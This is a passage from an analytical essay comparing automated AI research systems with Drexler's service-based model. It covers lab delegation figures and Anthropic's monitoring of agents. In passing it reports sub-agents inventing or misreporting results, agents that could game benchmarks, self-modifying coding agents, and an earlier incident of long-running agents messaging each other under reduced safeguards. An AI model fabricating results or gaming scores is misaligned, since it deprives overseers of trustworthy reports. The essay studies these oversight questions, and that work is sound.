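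Drexler's defenders can fairly reply that the incident did not test the arrangement he proposed. It involved long-running agents with tools, operating under reduced safeguards, whereas he recommends short, separate calls. A model that returns a plan and then stops cannot spend days exchanging messages with other agents. But if the protection comes from short calls and restricted tools, a laboratory gives up much of it when it lets a coding service run experiments for days, however narrow the assignment.

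## How automated research systems are built and what is delegated to them

How much of that protection remains in practice depends on the research systems laboratories build. In each system, as in the duplicates project, someone or something has to choose the question, divide the work, carry it out and judge the result.

Five systems show the range of designs. AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, searches for better computer programs. Google's Co-Scientist (2025) proposes and ranks scientific hypotheses, mostly in biomedicine. The AI Scientist (2024), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, takes a machine learning project from idea to finished paper, and a second version followed in 2025. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google workbench that helps mathematicians with open problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment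 Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents look for training methods that make a model less deceptive or less likely to flatter its users.

| System | Who chooses the question | Who splits the work | Who does it | Who judges it | What fills the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A person | A fixed procedure | A language model writes programs | A scoring program, usually from the user | General language models and ordinary programs |
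| Co-Scientist | A scientist | A supervisor agent | Agents that propose and refine hypotheses | Reviewing and ranking agents, then scientists | Gemini |
| AI Scientist | The system, within a field that people choose | A search over possible experiments (version 2) | Language model agents | The search, then peer reviewers in one trial | General language models |
| AI co-mathematician | A mathematician, in discussion with a coordinator | A project coordinator and the coordinators under it | Agents for literature, proofs and code | Reviewing agents, then the mathematician | Gemini |
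| Automated alignment researchers | People | The agents | The agents | Public safety benchmarks | Language model agents |

### A general model inside a fixed loop

AlphaEvolve comes closest to the core of the design system that Drexler described in 2019, which repeatedly proposes and scores candidates. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, an ordinary program that scores each candidate. The system shows a language model some of the programs it has collected so far, and the model writes altered versions. The system then runs these, scores them with the evaluator and adds the best correct ones to the collection. It also keeps some variety in the collection so that it doesn't fill up with near-copies of one program.

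Each call to the language model ends when it returns some code, and a fixed procedure, not the model, selects the programs for the next call. The user usually supplies the standard of success, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among the problems on which the method has worked. A program can measure success at all three.

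However, no part of this loop can check whether the evaluator's scores are valid. If a candidate scored high because test problems had leaked, the loop would select it, as the core of Drexler's design system would, and the next round would consist mostly of variations on that candidate.

People have to change the specification to prevent AlphaEvolve from producing invalid solutions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid ones. Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve also put considerable effort into choosing which problem to give it, and Zheng and colleagues report that these mathematicians try smaller runs or related problems first. AlphaEvolve doesn't need a general component in charge, because people choose the problems and revise the specification between runs.

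Chen and colleagues gave their agents more freedom, letting them propose both the training methods and the training data. The results were scored on several safety benchmarks. For each of the ten kinds of failure studied, the best methods significantly reduced the failure while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Starting the agents off with ideas from human researchers didn't improve their results.

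Agents that only have to raise a benchmark score may do so without making a model safer. To check for this, the researchers tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not worked on, in longer conversations meant to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods still worked, so they probably did more than exploit the original benchmark. But people had defined the ten failures, chosen how to measure them and thought of the extra checks, so the agents were supplying ideas for solving a problem that was already well specified.

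*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several other systems that depend on an automatic score. Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, repeatedly changes a small model's training code and measures each change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and an outer search keeps the versions that do best on programming benchmarks. Some parts of the search stay fixed, even though the agents modify themselves. This system doesn't refute Drexler's claim that AI can improve AI without modifying itself, but it shows that developers are still interested in self-modification.

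The designs with the least machine judgement at the top therefore work on tasks whose results a program can score. This is partly by construction, because a fixed loop has no other way to decide what to keep. It is also a much weaker claim than Drexler's original one about narrow services, because the component that writes the programs or proposes the training methods is a general model. A specialist model could probably replace the general one most easily in AlphaEvolve, because writing better code for a fixed purpose requires little other knowledge.

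### Many roles and one model

Co-Scientist has no program that can score a hypothesis about a disease, so its designers gave the judging to language models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a Supervisor that directs six specialised agents. The Generation agent proposes hypotheses, and the Reflection agent reviews them as a scientific referee would. The Ranking agent runs a tournament of debates between hypotheses, and the Evolution agent refines the top-ranked ones. The Proximity agent tracks which hypotheses are similar. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns across the reviews and debates, uses them to improve the other agents' next round, and writes an overview for the scientist.

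A tournament can identify the hypothesis that does best in debate, but showing whether it is true takes an experiment. Scientists tested some of the drugs the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, on cells in the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results justify only the claim that the system, guided by experts, produced candidates with some laboratory support. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also interprets experimental results and updates its hypotheses. Experts remain in charge there too, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery.

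The AI co-mathematician gives its coordinator the most responsibility. In one example, a mathematician wants an upper limit on the area of a sofa that can be moved around both left-hand and right-hand corners. Before starting work, the project coordinator asks which version of the problem to study and what kind of result would count. It then drafts a research question and a list of goals, which the mathematician edits and approves.

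Each goal then goes to a separate coordinator. One has an agent search the literature. Another designs a method of calculation, calls a version of Gemini to prove that the method would give a rigorous limit, and only then has the code written. A third runs the calculation once the code is ready. The system keeps a record of failed attempts, and if the agents get stuck, the project coordinator asks the mathematician for help.

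All of these specialised agents are ordinary calls to a language model, and the system needs no custom training. This directly supports the view that named roles are mostly one general model given different instructions. Co-Scientist, which also runs on Gemini, fits the same description. The project coordinator is a good candidate for a general agentic core, because it directs the other agents and shares its model with them. But a person has approved its goal in writing and can change it, and the goal covers only one project. This arrangement is very close to the one Drexler recommended in 2023.

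Sakana's system also chooses its own research questions. According to *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), the agents in the first version generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers in three areas of machine learning. The second version does this without ready-made code templates and searches a branching tree of possible experiments. Sakana submitted three of its papers to blind review for a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

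This result is an achievement but weak evidence of research ability. Kirgis and colleagues point to experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process. If three mediocre papers each have a 30 per cent chance of acceptance, at least one will get in about 66 per cent of the time. A later system, Intology's Zochi, had a paper accepted at a major language-processing conference, but people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

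### Narrow models at the edge

A protein-structure predictor is a narrow service of the kind Drexler had in mind in 2019. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks, but it can't select which proteins are worth studying or detect that a sequence came from a contaminated sample. A general model can call it as a tool, as Biomni, one of Drexler's later examples, calls its specialised biomedical tools.

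The AI co-mathematician currently uses only informal proofs, which other language model agents review. Zheng and colleagues explain where it would help to add AlphaProof, another Google system, which writes proofs in a formal language that a program can check. This would let a narrow component settle whether a proof is valid, while the coordinator would still decide what to prove.

Narrow models can therefore contribute a lot of expertise without determining the direction of the research. None of the five systems uses a narrow model to divide the work or choose the next step. When those tasks are automated, either a fixed procedure or a general language model does them.

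### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test without a fixed score, because a test with one can't show whether agents could take over the part of research that people do for AlphaEvolve. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. The agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded its work as they would any other submission.

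One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to build a detector to warn when a model that works on tables of data receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. The authors worded both questions without hinting at promising approaches.

Each project ran on Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The agent had five days, later extended to six, and a budget of $3,000 for its own use of the model. It could use rented processors for experiments, a computer and the open internet. It could delegate work to sub-agents and keep a research log. One sub-agent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a review form. The agent also had instructions to consult three outside AI reviewing tools.

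The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, sent out drafts for review and compiled complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they did none of the research. Nine of the eleven colleagues who had made predictions about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

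Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1. The graders objected to badly chosen data, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and writing that was very hard to follow. They thought well of the literature reviews, and the agents' early hypotheses were similar to the graders' own first ideas. Each agent also produced some minor but interesting findings.

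The logs show that the projects went wrong when the agents cut their exploration short. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. After five hours it settled on the first, which had given some basic positive results, and ignored the other two. The detector agent tried six approaches in 14 hours and rejected them all after quick experiments, mostly on artificially altered data. It then argued that no such detector could exist, although about 110 hours remained before its original deadline.

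Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier faults. This agent found a data set with real changes, which was a significant improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The result had most of the same faults as before.

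### The ability the agents lacked

Poor engineering can't explain the rejections, and neither can a shortage of initial ideas or of criticism. The referee sub-agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later raised. For instance, it observed that the failure of six hand-designed signals did not show that no useful signal existed. The human grader of the detector paper called the same inference "a huge leap".

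This is encouraging for Drexler's idea of separate critics. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the referee was another copy of the model that wrote the paper, and it also kept rejecting the drafts. But both papers deserved rejection, so a referee that rejected everything would have done just as well. The referees also listed serious and trivial faults together, which made the serious ones harder to pick out.

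The agents mostly failed at deciding what to do about the criticism. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. They gave too much weight to the one outside reviewing tool that had recommended acceptance. Neither agent started over, although either could have given the question to a new sub-agent with no record of the failed attempts. In terms of the six-service project, the coding and running services did well and the judging service did fairly well, but the design service chose poor tests and the next-step service kept to the same approach.

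Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some suspect a lack of creativity, and others poor judgement or a tendency to settle on a conclusion too early. The logs contain evidence for each explanation, but poor judgement about the early tests could have seriously harmed even a creative agent's research. Suppose two of six approaches would work if properly developed, and a quick test identifies a working approach 30 per cent of the time. The agent then has a 49 per cent chance of discarding both (0.7 × 0.7). With larger tests that identify a working approach 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Neither of the Opus agents used all its computing resources, so both could have run larger tests. They seem to have read too much into negative results from small ones.

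Simple rules didn't make up for this. The researchers told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a sub-agent judged that they had explored enough, but the agents still committed themselves too early. In the repeat, a script restarted the agent with a new review whenever it stopped with time and money left. The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, revise the harness after some trial runs, and it made sweeping changes based on a single case. Better rules may exist, but these attempts count against the idea that a fixed script can direct open-ended research.

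They also lend some support to Ngo's argument that whatever combines the work needs broad understanding. But putting a general agent in charge did not guarantee that understanding. These agents had full control of their projects and still lacked the judgement to use it. They were much better at routine supervision. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case.

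Kirgis and colleagues found that this kind of research goes badly when neither a machine nor a person decides when to run a larger test or drop a hopeless approach. A person might have made these decisions in a few minutes a day and told the agent what to do. The researchers didn't test this, so their results don't show that a machine has to be able to make the decisions itself.

Two questions are also a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they disclose this bias. The results might not apply to stronger models. Trial runs with Opus 4.8's extended reasoning switched off produced poorer literature reviews and much worse writing, so at least part of the work improves with the model. Weakening that one model worsened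 quite different parts of the project, which also fits the idea that it serves as a general agentic core.

In Chen and colleagues' successful work on alignment failures, the agents could see from a score whether a method worked, while those in the NeurIPS test had to judge that for themselves. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the score. But it suggests that how useful automated researchers are to a laboratory depends heavily on how much of its work people can reduce to a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know what share of frontier AI development that is.

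### How much work laboratories hand over

Two laboratories have published figures on how they use agents in their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure relies on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

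Anthropic reported no work at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a system at that level as one that would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human help. AL5 therefore differs from the work that Claude now leads partly in that the system would choose the problem itself.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and other documents and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI contribution. Anthropic calls the resulting index a prototype.

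The headline figure of 26 per cent depends a good deal on where the grader draws the line between close direction and supervision. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3, just below the "leads" level. If a slightly more generous grader had moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level, the figure would have been about 32 per cent. Still, the grader's choice of line is unlikely to explain most of the rise from under 1 per cent six months earlier.

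OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sums up the arrangement as people deciding what to do while agents take on bounded pieces of the work, which also fairly describes the later form of Drexler's model.

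The agents often needed human help with longer tasks, and over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. Less than half of those successes were therefore unaided, and the unaided share of all attempts must be lower because the figure leaves out failures. If, for example, 60 per cent of attempts succeeded and 55 per cent of those needed help, 27 per cent of attempts would have succeeded unaided. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear.

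High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents wrote, but this is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because plans are short. If an agent writes a 2,000-token plan and then 2 million tokens of code and test results, planning makes up only 0.1 per cent of its output, even though the plan determined the rest. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities is better evidence, though it is the company's own account of itself.

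### What the outside check adds

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, with access to confidential data and staff, and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found people remained in control and most of the gains came from using AI as an assistant. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

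If METR is right, AI can greatly accelerate research without anyone handing a whole research programme to an agent. This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that automating the parts is valuable in itself. It is weaker evidence for his claim about narrow services, because the assistant involved is a general model.

Readers outside the company can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing this evidence makes the work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the details would help others speed up as well.

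Staff estimates are a poor substitute. In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model judged themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Some of the gap between that and a 1.9-fold acceleration may be real, since progress also depends on computing power and on steps that AI does not speed up. But METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and because people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

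The figures support the prediction that competition would push people out of detailed work. When a task moves from AL3 to AL4, the researcher stops directing each piece of it and starts supervising the whole. In Drexler's terms, people are moving from participation to guidance and monitoring. AI systems are also taking over much of the monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

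None of these measures shows whether an agent has a goal that outlasts its task. An agent at AL4 may stop for good when it delivers its result, and 30,000 agents could each be doing a small, separate job. A rise in the index therefore shows a shift towards agents only in the ordinary sense of the word, and is equally compatible with well-bounded services and with a system whose notes and standing instructions carry a goal from one project to the next.

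Claude does a large part of more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work, so replacing it with a much weaker model would probably slow down almost every kind of task. Claude therefore comes close to passing the replacement test for a general core across an entire company. By Anthropic's own account, it does not yet pass the other test, because people still decide which problems the agents work on.
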